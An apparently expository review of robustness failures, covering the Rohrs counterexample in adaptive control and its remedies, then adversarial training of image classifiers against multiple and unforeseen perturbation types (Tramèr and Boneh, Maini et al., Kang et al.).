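The second factor is the neglected dynamics. It has two poles, at −15 ± 2j, so its response to a sudden change dies away about 15 times faster than that of the modelled part. It multiplies slow signals by almost exactly 1, so a designer who tested the plant only with slow signals would not notice it. But it raises the relative degree from 1 to 3. At 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second), the modelled part lags by 86 degrees and the neglected part by 94, for a total lag of 180 degrees, or half a cycle.

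With constant gains, the first-order model is stable for every negative k_y. The full plant is stable only while 229 − 458k_y is below 31 × 259, which requires k_y to be above about −17. The ideal gain of −1 is far from that limit, so the neglected dynamics would not destabilise the plant if the gains settled at their ideal values.

Rohrs and colleagues identified what can push the gains away. Suppose the error contains a sine wave a sin ωt and the output contains c sin ωt. The adaptation law multiplies them:

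ac sin² ωt = (ac/2)(1 − cos 2ωt)

The average of this product is ac/2. The law integrates it, so k_y changes by about act/2 after time t. The controller then multiplies k_y by the output again, which produces a sine wave at the original frequency with amplitude ac²t/2. An error of constant size therefore produces a control signal that keeps growing, and the ratio of the signal to the error has no upper bound. Rohrs and colleagues call this an operator of infinite gain, and it means the small-gain theorem cannot guarantee stability.

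At 16.1 radians per second, the plant delays the wave by half a cycle, and the sign reversal in the feedback loop adds another half. The wave therefore returns in step with itself and reinforces the error. It grows steadily until amplification around the loop exceeds 1, and then every signal grows very quickly.

At other frequencies the error may not grow, but if it persists, the gains can still drift. The clearest case is a command of zero with a constant disturbance d added to the measured output. The reference model stays at zero, so e = −y and dk_y/dt = −y², which is never positive, so k_y can only fall. In the first-order model this only makes the loop more stable, but in the full plant k_y eventually falls past −17.

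### The simulated failures

Rohrs and colleagues started the gains at k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14, which would have kept the loop stable if held constant. The table gives the main runs from the journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985). Both versions use the same plant, neglected dynamics and critical frequency.

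| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability in 20 seconds |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable within 72 seconds |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | unstable within 560 seconds |
| 0 | constant 3.0 | unstable within 1,120 seconds |

The 8-radian command had a larger sine wave than the 16.1-radian command but did not destabilise the loop, because the lag at 8 radians was only 133 degrees. When the 8-radian wave entered as a disturbance, the loop did fail, but more slowly. The output seemed to have settled into a steady oscillation while k_y continued to drift.

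The two versions use very different disturbance sizes. The 1982 paper gives values of a few millionths, including a constant disturbance of 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, and remarks on how small they are. The 1985 paper uses 0.5 and 3.0, and adds that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output. For a constant disturbance d, the measured output settles near d/(1 − 2k_y). With this output, the adaptation law moves k_y from −0.65 to −17 in about 7,200/d² seconds. That is 800 seconds for d = 3.0, which agrees with the 1985 paper's run, but about 25 million years for d = 3.0 × 10⁻⁶. The 1982 values are therefore probably misprints or reflect a difference in units, and the larger ones are safer to cite.

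### What the stability proofs covered

These failures do not contradict the proofs. In this example, the proofs covered every plant of the form dy/dt = −ay + bu with b positive, however wrong the designer's guesses for a and b. This is parametric uncertainty, a kind of structured uncertainty in which only the coefficients are unknown. The simulated plant has two more poles, and no values of a and b can reproduce its 180-degree lag. A set of plants can thus be unlimited in size and still exclude a plant that behaves almost identically at low frequencies. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) likewise argued that the strictly positive real condition, which is central to the proofs, is not robust because small neglected time constants can destroy it.

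Adding the missing poles to the model would fix this example but not the general problem. Rohrs and colleagues argued that every physical plant has further unmodelled dynamics at high enough frequencies, so a designer can never list them all.

A method with a stronger proof can also perform worse when its assumptions fail. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 1989) compares two rules for adjusting a single gain that multiplies the command. The MIT rule multiplies the error by the reference model's output, while the SPR (strictly positive real) rule multiplies the error by the command. When the model is perfect apart from an unknown gain, the SPR rule is stable at any speed of adaptation, but the MIT rule can become unstable if it adapts too fast.

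Åström then added one pole that the model had left out, 16 times faster than the modelled one, and analysed slow adaptation. The correct gain was 1.0. With a command at 3.9 radians per second, the gain settled at 1.059 under the MIT rule and 21.5 under the SPR rule. At 4.1 radians per second, it settled at 1.066 under the MIT rule and had no stable value under the SPR rule. An engineer who compared the rules under the assumed model would have picked the SPR rule.

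The comparison with adversarial training is limited because an adaptive controller keeps learning while it operates, so a disturbance can move its parameters into a dangerous range. This cannot happen to a classifier whose parameters stay fixed after training.

### Åström's reply and the dispute over excitation

The 1982 paper concluded that engineers could not confidently use any of the algorithms it considered in practical designs, because instability was highly probable. In his doctoral thesis, *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, Rohrs (1982) argued that the infinite-gain operator appeared to be common to all adaptive algorithms.

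Karl Johan Åström, whose self-tuning regulator was among the criticised algorithms, responded with *Analysis of Rohrs Counterexamples to Adaptive Control* (Åström, 1983) and *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (Åström, 1984). He summarised his position in a commentary printed after the 1985 paper, accepting that the simulated controller misbehaved and that neglected dynamics could make it unstable. But he thought infinite gain was an incomplete explanation. In his view, the main problem was that the command did not contain enough information to determine both gains.

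In the example, the plant's output under a constant command settles at the right value whenever k_y + k_r = 0.5. The ideal pair (−1, 1.5) satisfies this equation, but so does (−20, 20.5), which makes the full plant unstable. A constant command doesn't provide enough information to tell the two pairs apart, so a disturbance can push the gains along the line defined by the equation without producing a lasting error in the output. A sine wave in the command provides enough information to determine both gains, a condition engineers call persistent excitation. Åström added that the wave must be slow enough to avoid exciting the neglected dynamics and large enough to outweigh the disturbances.

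Rohrs and colleagues accepted part of this, writing in 1985 that sufficient excitation might overcome some of the problems, but that the tolerable modelling error might still be extremely small. They also pointed out that their destabilising commands already met the usual test for excitation. The command 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t contains plenty of information, but at a frequency where the first-order model is badly wrong. The two sides largely agreed on this point, since Åström also required excitation at low frequencies.

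Åström conceded that a designer may have no control over the command. In that case he recommended monitoring the excitation and, when it is too weak, either adding a test signal or switching off adaptation. The 1985 paper also softened its conclusion, limiting its criticism to the algorithms as published and allowing their use with safety nets such as a backup controller known to be stable. That year Rohrs and Åström also co-wrote *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (Rohrs, Stein and Åström, 1985).

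Twenty years later, Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, agreed that practitioners had good reason to distrust adaptive control. He described the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive algorithms, and as one of several unexpected instabilities that engineers had to explain and fix before adaptive control could be trusted. He also reviewed the idea that a model identified from data is valid only for a limited range of controllers. An adaptive controller can leave that range by changing its own gains.

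### Remedies and their assumptions

The debate led to practical advice to adapt less readily. Wittenmark (1986), in *On the Role of Filters in Adaptive Control*, reported a consensus that adaptive control could be useful but needed extreme care. He recommended a basic design that tolerates unmodelled dynamics, filters that concentrate the estimation on the frequencies that matter, and a switch that stops the estimation when the data are poor. Rohrs and colleagues had found that filtering alone did not work, because filtering the error, for example, only moved the destabilising input to a lower frequency.

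Other remedies change the adaptation law to stop the gains from drifting. Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, applied one to the Rohrs plant:

dk_y/dt = γ(y e − ν y² k_y)

Here γ sets the speed of adaptation, and the new term pulls k_y back towards zero with strength set by ν. The law for k_r has a matching term. As adaptation becomes very fast, the controller approaches the fixed rule u = 2(y_m − y)/ν, which keeps the plant stable only if ν is above 0.117. At that value the feedback gain 2/ν is about 17, the same limit as before. Nguyen chose ν = 0.426 so that the system could tolerate 45 degrees of extra lag. But with this ν, the output settles about 10 percent too low under a constant command.

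Nguyen's calculation uses the full transfer function, including the factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229) that the original designer left out. It shows that the modified law can stabilise this plant, but not how to choose ν when the missing dynamics are unknown. Nguyen acknowledges that in that case such modifications reduce the problem but do not entirely remove it.

In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved a more general result for projection, which keeps the gains within a preset range. With projection, all signals remain bounded for any command and for a class of neglected dynamics that includes Rohrs's. They described most earlier answers to the counterexample as qualitative or local, and noted that these often relied on persistent excitation.

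Newer proofs can include the missing dynamics in the stated uncertainty. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) adds an unmodelled term η to the plant's equation and gives a stability guarantee when

|η| ≤ δ(1 + ‖Y‖ + ‖U‖)

where Y and U collect the outputs and inputs on which the plant's next output depends, and δ must not exceed a threshold δ₀. The designer no longer needs to know the form of the missing dynamics, but does need a limit on their size. If the plant model is a neural network, a larger network may leave a smaller η but can also lower δ₀, so a more accurate model does not necessarily make the guarantee easier to satisfy.

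## When robustness to one perturbation excludes another: a two-feature model, MNIST and CIFAR-10

A designer who learns that attackers use a second kind of alteration can add it to the perturbation set and train against both, but there may be no classifier with low risk on the enlarged set. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) constructed a simple statistical problem in which no such classifier exists, although each attack alone is easy to resist. They then measured how much of this conflict appears in neural networks trained on real images.

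### One strong feature and many weak ones

The problem, which they took from earlier work by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, has two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input consists of d + 1 numbers:

x₀ = y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise

x₁, …, x_d = independent normal variables with mean ηy and standard deviation 1

The strong feature x₀ alone usually predicts the label correctly. Each of the other features is weak because its mean is tiny compared with its random variation, but the sum of many of them is informative. Tramèr and Boneh set η = α/√d for a constant α, which keeps the sum equally informative however many weak features there are.

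With d = 10,000 and α = 2, each weak feature has mean 0.02y, and its sign matches the label only 50.8 percent of the time. The sum of all 10,000 has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches the label about 97.7 percent of the time. We assume the strong feature matches the label equally often.

An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.04 can move every weak feature by 0.04 away from the label. For an input labelled +1, this lowers the mean of the sum of the weak features from 200 to −200, and the sum's sign matches the label only 2.3 percent of the time. The strong feature falls from 1 to 0.96 at worst, so its sign doesn't change.

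An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can use all of it to change the strong feature from +1 to −1. Using the same budget on the weak features would only lower the mean of their sum from 200 to 198.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of four classifiers. The third classifier counts the strong feature as +150 or −150 and adds it to the weak sum, a rule that Tramèr and Boneh use in another proof.

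| Classifier | Unaltered | L-infinity 0.04 | L1 2 | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 97.7 | 97.7 | 0 | 48.9 |
| Sign of the weak sum | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.6 | 49.9 |
| Both combined | 99.3 | 30.2 | 68.8 | 49.5 |
| Always answers +1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Combining the features gives the best accuracy on unaltered inputs, but the average under attack stays just below 50 percent.

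### Why no classifier resists both

Theorem 1 extends this to every possible classifier f. Let S∞ be the L-infinity ball with budget 2η and S₁ the L1 ball with budget 2, and let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

½ [R_S∞(f) + R_S₁(f)] ≥ ½

so the accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100 percent. Tramèr and Boneh call two such perturbation types mutually exclusive. With two classes, this means that no classifier has a lower average error across both types than one that ignores its input.

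The proof uses inputs whose strong feature looks like class +1 and whose weak features look like class −1. An attacker can produce such an input by starting from a +1 input and shifting the weak features, or by starting from a −1 input and reversing the strong one. Both methods produce the same distribution of inputs. If the classifier answers +1 on these inputs with probability p, it is right with probability p when the original class was +1 and with probability 1 − p when it was −1.

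Let q be the probability that it answers +1 on the opposite mixture, with a strong feature from class −1 and weak features from class +1. Averaging over the two labels gives

accuracy under the L-infinity shift = ½(1 + p − q)

accuracy under the L1 change = ½(1 + q − p)

These add up to 1, and an attacker who searches for a more damaging perturbation can only lower them. The argument does not depend on the classifier's architecture or training, so neither a larger network nor more data would help.

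The theorem depends on the sizes of the two perturbation sets. If the L1 budget were below 1, the strong feature would keep its sign under both attacks, and a classifier that used only that feature would be right 97.7 percent of the time against either. The theorem therefore does not show that L1 and L-infinity robustness are incompatible in general.

### Noise against rotation and translation

Theorem 2 replaces the L1 attacker with one who slightly rotates or shifts the picture. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features on a grid, like pixels, and let the strong feature vary around y with standard deviation 1/α. The weak features all have the same distribution, so the attacker gains nothing by rearranging them and can only benefit from moving the strong feature to one of N positions. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, N = 7 × 7 = 49.

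A classifier can resist this attacker by ignoring all N positions and adding up the remaining weak features, but L-infinity noise then defeats it. If the classifier relies on the strong feature instead, the attacker can hide that feature among the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh prove that the average error across the two attacks is at least ½ minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

The proof again makes inputs from opposite classes look alike. When the strong feature moves to a random one of N positions, its value of about +1 or −1 is hard to pick out because the neighbouring values also vary by about 1. The result is almost the same whether the strong feature indicated the right class or the wrong one. An attacker can therefore make an ordinary input nearly indistinguishable from one with a reversed strong feature. The rest follows the first proof.

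With the numbers used above and N = 49, a classifier that uses only the strong feature has an error of 2.7 percent under L-infinity noise. A classifier that sums the 9,952 weak features that the shift cannot affect has an error of 2.3 percent under rotation and translation. But Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5 percent across the two attacks.

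### Training on several perturbation types

To test for the trade-off on real images, Tramèr and Boneh extended adversarial training in two ways. Both run a separate attack for each perturbation type on every training picture. The "max" scheme trains only on the altered version of each picture with the highest loss, while the "avg" scheme trains on all the altered versions. The max scheme is meant to defend against an attacker who picks the most damaging type for each picture, or equivalently one whose perturbation set is the union of the separate sets.

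They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The spatial attacks rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels. The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, against the union of perturbation types on 1,000 test images. To set the ceiling, they trained a separate network on each perturbation type, tested it against that type, and took the lowest score. A single network could reach that ceiling if learning one kind of robustness did not reduce the other.

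| Data and attacks | Ceiling | "Max" | "Avg" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity and spatial | 91.4 | 83.8 | 82.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | 66.2 | 61.1 | 59.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and spatial | 71.0 | 65.7 | 65.2 |
| MNIST, L-infinity, L1 and L2 | 71.8 | 52.4 | 49.9 |

In the first three rows, the max scheme falls 5 to 8 points short of the ceiling. Tramèr and Boneh report that training on several types usually adds 5 to 10 points of error. Leaving a type out adds far more. The CIFAR-10 network trained only on L-infinity noise had 71.0 percent accuracy against that noise, but 16.4 percent when the attacker could use either that noise or L1 changes, and 8.7 percent when the attacker could use either that noise or spatial changes.

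Part of the drop in accuracy may come from imperfect training. The attack fills the empty corners of a rotated CIFAR-10 picture with black, so a network could detect rotated pictures and treat them differently from noisy ones. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this would give the best possible average accuracy across the two perturbation types, about 77 percent. The avg scheme, which trains for that average, reached 73.0 percent.

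### Masked gradients on MNIST

The 19-point shortfall on MNIST with three norms has an additional cause. Almost every MNIST pixel is close to 0 (background) or 1 (ink). Training against L-infinity noise of up to 0.3 produced a first layer with threshold filters, which output zero until a pixel rises above 0.3 or, for some filters, 0.7. Noise of 0.3 cannot push a background pixel over the threshold, so the filters remove the noise.

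An L1 or L2 attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels and push those over the threshold. But below the threshold the filter's output is flat, so its gradient is zero and gives a gradient-based attack no indication of which pixels to change. Attacks that use only the network's decisions, such as the Boundary Attack, do not have this problem. Against L2 changes of up to 2, the L-infinity-trained network kept 78.1 percent accuracy under PGD, which uses gradients, but 14.0 percent under the Boundary Attack.

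This settles whether the high accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' original MNIST network under L2 changes reflected real transfer or masked gradients. Tramèr and Boneh found the same threshold filters in that network. Its robustness to L1 and L2 attacks is no better than that of an undefended network, and may be worse.

Gradient masking also spoiled the training on all three norms. The max and avg schemes used gradient-based attacks, so a network could lower its training loss by hiding the gradient instead of becoming robust. Both networks learned threshold filters. Training on the L2 attack alone happened to avoid this. Under L2 PGD, the L2-trained network scored 74.7 percent and the L-infinity-trained one 78.1 percent. When Tramèr and Boneh took the worst result from all their L2 attacks, the L2-trained network scored 71.8 percent and the L-infinity-trained one only 11.3 percent. The gradient-based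 training objective therefore favoured the far less robust network.

### Attacks that mix perturbation types

The union lets an attacker choose a different perturbation type for each picture, but not combine types in the same picture. Tramèr and Boneh also studied affine attacks, which divide a single budget between two types. For example, an attacker might use 30 percent of the permitted rotation and 70 percent of the permitted noise.

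In the two-feature model with the budgets changed to 0.03 for L-infinity and 3 for L1, the rule that adds ±150 to the weak sum is right at least 65 percent of the time against the union. But an affine attacker can use a third of the L1 budget to move the strong feature from ±1 to 0, and two thirds of the L-infinity budget to move the mean of every weak feature from ±0.02 to 0. Nothing in the input then depends on the label, so no classifier can do better than 50 percent.

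This alteration lies outside both original sets, so training on their union does not cover it. It changes the strong feature by 1, far beyond the L-infinity budget, and the total change of 201 far exceeds the L1 budget.

For a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and checks the sign, mixing two kinds of norm-bounded noise gives the attacker no advantage. If the full budget of one type lowers the score by 3 and the full budget of the other lowers it by 5, an equal mixture lowers it by 4. Rotation differs because its effect need not grow in proportion to its budget. In the model, the most damaging move may send the strong feature to the adjacent position, which takes 2 of the 49 permitted positions and leaves 96 percent of the noise budget. If a picture is safe by a margin of 1.1, and that move and the full noise each remove 1, neither attack succeeds alone, but the mixture succeeds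 because it removes 1.96.

Neural networks followed the same pattern when Tramèr and Boneh attacked the ones trained with the max scheme.

| Data and attacks | Accuracy against the union | Accuracy against affine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity and spatial | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and spatial | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |

Combining noise with rotation lowered accuracy by 10 to 21 points, while combining two kinds of noise lowered it by 3. Hsiung and colleagues' attacks were more permissive because they applied each alteration in turn at its full budget. The affine results show that a network can be vulnerable to combinations even when the attacker has to divide one budget between the alterations.

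### Better training on unions of norm balls

Later work focused on the union of the L1, L2 and L-infinity balls. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) argued that separate attacks search the union poorly because each one ignores the other balls. Its method, multi steepest descent, runs a single attack that tries a step for each norm at every iteration, projects each result back into the corresponding ball, and keeps the one with the highest loss.

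On MNIST, with the same budgets Tramèr and Boneh used, this gave 58.4 percent accuracy against the union. Their own versions of the max and avg schemes reached 42.1 and 34.9 percent. The new network had fewer threshold filters and resisted gradient-free attacks better. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 47.0 percent, compared with 40.6 for avg and 34.9 for max.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, reduced the training computation by leaving out L2. A linear classifier that resists everything in the L1 and L-infinity balls also resists every mixture of the two, for the same reason that affine attacks gain nothing against it. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 for L1 and 8/255 for L-infinity, the union of the two balls contains an L2 ball of radius about 0.22, but the set of mixtures contains one of radius 0.61,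 more than the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Croce and Hein only conjectured that the result would hold approximately for neural networks, since these are not linear.

Their experiments support the conjecture. An 18-layer network trained on L-infinity noise had 48.1 percent accuracy against that noise but 7.7 percent against L1 changes, and therefore 7.7 percent against the union. After three more passes through the training data, with either an L1 or an L-infinity attack on each batch, its accuracy against the union rose to 42.2 percent. Accuracy against L2 changes rose from 59.8 to 68.1 percent without any L2 training, and accuracy against L-infinity noise fell by about 4 points. Each pass took about a third as long as a pass under the max scheme.

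*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) addressed the loss of L-infinity robustness directly. For each picture that the network classifies correctly under L-infinity noise, the method pulls the network's output under the L1 attack towards its output under that noise. It also blends in the parts of an ordinary training update that point in a similar direction to the adversarial one. Jiang and Singh used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, to compare the method with earlier results for 18-layer networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The figures are percentages.

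| Training method | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avg | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| Max | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| Croce and Hein | 82.2 | 42.7 | 67.5 | 53.6 | 42.4 |
| Jiang and Singh | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 |

The large advantage over max that Maini and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 disappears here. The best result is 0.6 points above the original max scheme, about as much as scores vary between training runs. Croce and Hein's model trained only against L-infinity attacks had 48.1 percent accuracy against those attacks, so defending against all three norms lowers accuracy by roughly 4 points on this network. Most of the network's remaining errors against the union come from the difficulty of L-infinity noise alone.

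Larger networks and extra data helped more. Jiang and Singh reached 53.3 percent on CIFAR-10 by fine-tuning a much larger network originally trained with extra images. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they reached 29.1 percent, compared with 23.4 percent for Croce and Hein's method on the same network.

Training on the three norms also helped somewhat against attacks outside the union. Jiang and Singh tested a 28-layer network on six unforeseen attacks, including simulated snow, fog and elastic warping. Accuracy against the most damaging of the six attacks on each picture was 19.1 percent after L-infinity training, 24.4 percent after max training and 26.1 percent with their method. However, accuracy under fog was lower than after L-infinity training alone.

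### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent gains against the union have been small. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that reduces correlations among a network's weights. Adding this penalty to Jiang and Singh's method on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy against the union from 59.1 to 59.9 percent with a smaller L-infinity budget of 2/255, and from 37.1 to 37.5 percent with a larger L2 budget of 1.5. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate copy of the network for each norm and periodically averages the copies' parameters, to avoid forcing one network to learn conflicting tasks at once.

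In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) considered 21 types of attack, including norm-bounded noise, blur, fog and warping. They started from an L-infinity-trained network, fine-tuned it briefly on one type at a time and recorded how its accuracy against the others changed. The gains and losses summed to slightly less than zero. Training on norm-bounded noise improved robustness to most of the other distortions, but training on most of those distortions reduced robustness to norm-bounded noise.

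Mixing all 21 types throughout training raised average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 33.5 percent to between 51.2 and 52.1 percent across the six methods that Wang, Wei and colleagues compared. Their own method attacks each batch with one type, chosen according to how much recent training on that type has helped overall. It scored 51.8 percent and took about a twentieth of the time needed to run every attack on every batch. These are weighted averages across attack types, so they do not show how the networks would fare against an attacker who picks the most damaging type for each picture.

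### What the theorems leave open about real images

Tramèr and Boneh note that their data are much simpler than real images and are not necessarily evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suggest that networks may be vulnerable because they learn superficial patterns that resemble the features in the model.

Both proofs depend on attacks that make inputs from opposite classes impossible, or nearly impossible, to tell apart. The true label stays the same by definition, but no observer could reliably recover it from the altered input. By contrast, a person can still recognise a cat in a noisy photograph or a dog in a slightly rotated one, so photographs altered within the usual budgets still contain the information needed to classify them, even if the network does not use it.

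*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that images from different classes in four datasets are much farther apart than the usual attack budgets. It also proved that a classifier with perfect accuracy and robustness exists whenever classes are separated this way. The proof uses one distance measure at a time, so it does not directly settle whether a classifier can be robust to perturbations under several measures at once.

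In a more general geometric setting, *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) showed that the decision boundary most robust to L2 changes generally differs from the one most robust to L-infinity changes. When they differ, no boundary can be the best in every norm, but here too one boundary might still be good enough in all of them.

If such classifiers exist for photographs, the difficulty is in finding them. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) attributes the problem to the difficulty of learning robust classifiers that generalise to new pictures, and stresses the amount of training data. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 networks fit this explanation. Trained on two perturbation types, they reached 100 percent accuracy on the training pictures but at most 65.7 percent on test pictures against the union of the two. More data might therefore narrow the gap on photographs,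 though it could not in the two-feature model.

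## Image classifiers trained against one distortion and tested on others

Even a designer who trains a classifier on several kinds of distortion will leave some out. In two large experiments in 2019, researchers at OpenAI and several US universities measured how well training against one kind protects a classifier against others. Moderate training gave partial protection against unseen distortions, but heavier training reduced that protection.

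### Thirty-two attacks of five types

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) applies five types of attack to images from ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet. Three are the familiar L1, L2 and L-infinity noise. The fourth changes the strengths of the wave patterns that JPEG files use to store small blocks of a picture, and limits the largest change to any strength. The fifth, an elastic warp, moves every pixel a short distance and smooths the movements so that neighbouring pixels move together.

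Each type of distortion came in six or seven sizes, for a total of 32 attacks. Kang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, against each type at a range of sizes and then ran all 32 attacks on every trained network. The attacker had to make the network give a specific wrong label, drawn at random from 99. This is harder than causing any error, so the scores are higher than they would be under the untargeted attacks common in CIFAR-10 research.

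Training against elastic warps gave the clearest case of harm. Once the training budget reached 4, raising it further generally improved accuracy against strong warps but reduced it against every attack of the other four types. In their follow-up study, Kang and colleagues use a scale where 100 roughly matches a network trained for the attack in question. As the elastic budget rose from 2 to 4 to 8, the score against warps rose from 68 to 81 to 91, while the score against L-infinity noise fell from 37 to 36 to 31. Heavy elastic training therefore removed some of the transfer that lighter training had produced, but the network still did much better against this noise than an ordinarily trained one, which scored 7.3.

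Training on L2 noise transferred better than training on L-infinity noise. At matched budgets, the L2-trained networks were slightly less accurate against L-infinity attacks but more accurate against all other attacks.

### Why one distortion size can mislead

An elastic warp of size 4 and L-infinity noise of size 8 are measured in different units, so a tester can't match their strengths by comparing those numbers. If the test warp is too weak, robustness seems to transfer because almost any network withstands it, but if the warp is too strong, transfer seems impossible because every network fails, including one trained on warps.

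Kang and colleagues show the first mistake with a network trained on very large L2 changes. It appears to resist small elastic warps well, but its accuracy collapses under larger ones. In the earlier study, they deliberately limited their results to a badly matched range of sizes, which made the L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they did in the full results.

They therefore set limits on the size of each attack. The smallest size should barely reduce the accuracy of a network trained against that attack. The largest should either defeat such a network or make the picture hard for people to recognise. The spacing between sizes within this range is still arbitrary, so they drew only conclusions that would hold under a different spacing. The elastic result meets this standard because accuracy fell against every size of every other type of attack.

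### Fog, snow and the UAR score

The follow-up study introduced the benchmark ImageNet-UA (for "unforeseen attacks"). Kang and colleagues added three attacks to the original five and trained six networks against each, for a total of 48. The fog attack adjusts the inputs of an algorithm that draws random cloud patterns. The snow attack chooses the brightness and direction of simulated flakes. The Gabor attack covers the picture with patches of striped noise and adjusts properties such as the stripes' orientation. Random versions of these distortions had little effect on classifiers, while optimised versions did far more damage. The most effective snowflakes were fainter than those in random heavy snow.

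To compare such different attacks, the benchmark divides a network's accuracy by the accuracy that a defender could have reached by training for the attack. Call this second quantity ATA, for adversarial training accuracy. For attack A at size ε, it is the best accuracy that any ResNet-50 in the study achieved after training against A, at whatever training budget worked best. The score for unforeseen attack robustness, or UAR, uses six sizes:

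UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

where Acc is the accuracy of the network under test. A score near 100 means that the network does about as well as one whose designer knew the attack in advance.

For L-infinity noise, the six ATA values fall from 84.6 percent at size 1 to 12.9 percent at size 32, with an average of 60.5. Sizes are in steps of the 0-to-255 pixel scale, so 8 means 8/255. For fog, the average is 74.9. A network with an average accuracy of 50 percent would get a UAR of 83 against L-infinity noise but only 67 against fog, because a defender who trained for fog could have done much better.

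Kang and colleagues chose the six sizes so that each attack's ATA values would resemble those for L-infinity noise, but this worked only partly. At the largest fog size, a network trained on fog still scored 64.7 percent, so human confusion must have set the upper limit. The division corrects for the remaining differences.

The overall score is the mean UAR over six attacks: L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor. It leaves out L2 and L-infinity noise because designers commonly train on them.

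### How transfer rises and falls with the training budget

The table gives results for networks trained on L-infinity or L2 noise. Accuracy on unaltered pictures is in percent, and the other columns are UAR scores.

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | Mean of six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
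| L-infinity, 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| L-infinity, 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Raising the L-infinity training budget to 4 improved scores against both L-infinity noise and unforeseen attacks, and the mean score on unforeseen attacks tripled from 14.0 to 42.3. Raising the budget from 4 to 32 added another 16 points to the L-infinity score but lowered the mean on unforeseen attacks by 10.5 points, almost to its value at a budget of 1. A designer who tested only with L-infinity noise would have seen steady improvement up to a budget of 16 and picked a network that was worse on average against unforeseen attacks than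 the one trained at 4.

Even the best transfer was partial. The best L2-trained network scored 50.7 across the six unforeseen attacks, while networks trained against a particular attack scored above 80 on it, and often above 90. L2 training improved robustness to every unforeseen attack except fog.

Adding a second type of noise to training barely helped. Kang and colleagues used Tramèr and Boneh's max scheme to train against both L-infinity and L2 noise. This took twice as much computation as L2 training alone and raised the best mean score only from 50.7 to 50.9. Training against both L-infinity and L1 noise worked less well than L1 training alone, even against L1 attacks.

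### Possible explanations

Kang and colleagues interpret the decline as a form of overfitting, in which the network adapts so closely to large L-infinity changes that it generalises less well to other attacks. This interpretation describes the pattern but doesn't explain what changes inside the network.

Part of the decline comes from a general loss of accuracy. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 83.9 percent at a budget of 4 to 70.8 percent at a budget of 32, and a network can't be robust on pictures it already gets wrong. If the mean score on unforeseen attacks had fallen in the same proportion, it would have ended at 35.7 instead of 31.8, so lost accuracy could account for roughly 60 percent of the drop. But the L2 network with a budget of 4,800 was even less accurate on unaltered pictures and still scored 50.5, so heavy training does not have to reduce transfer this much.

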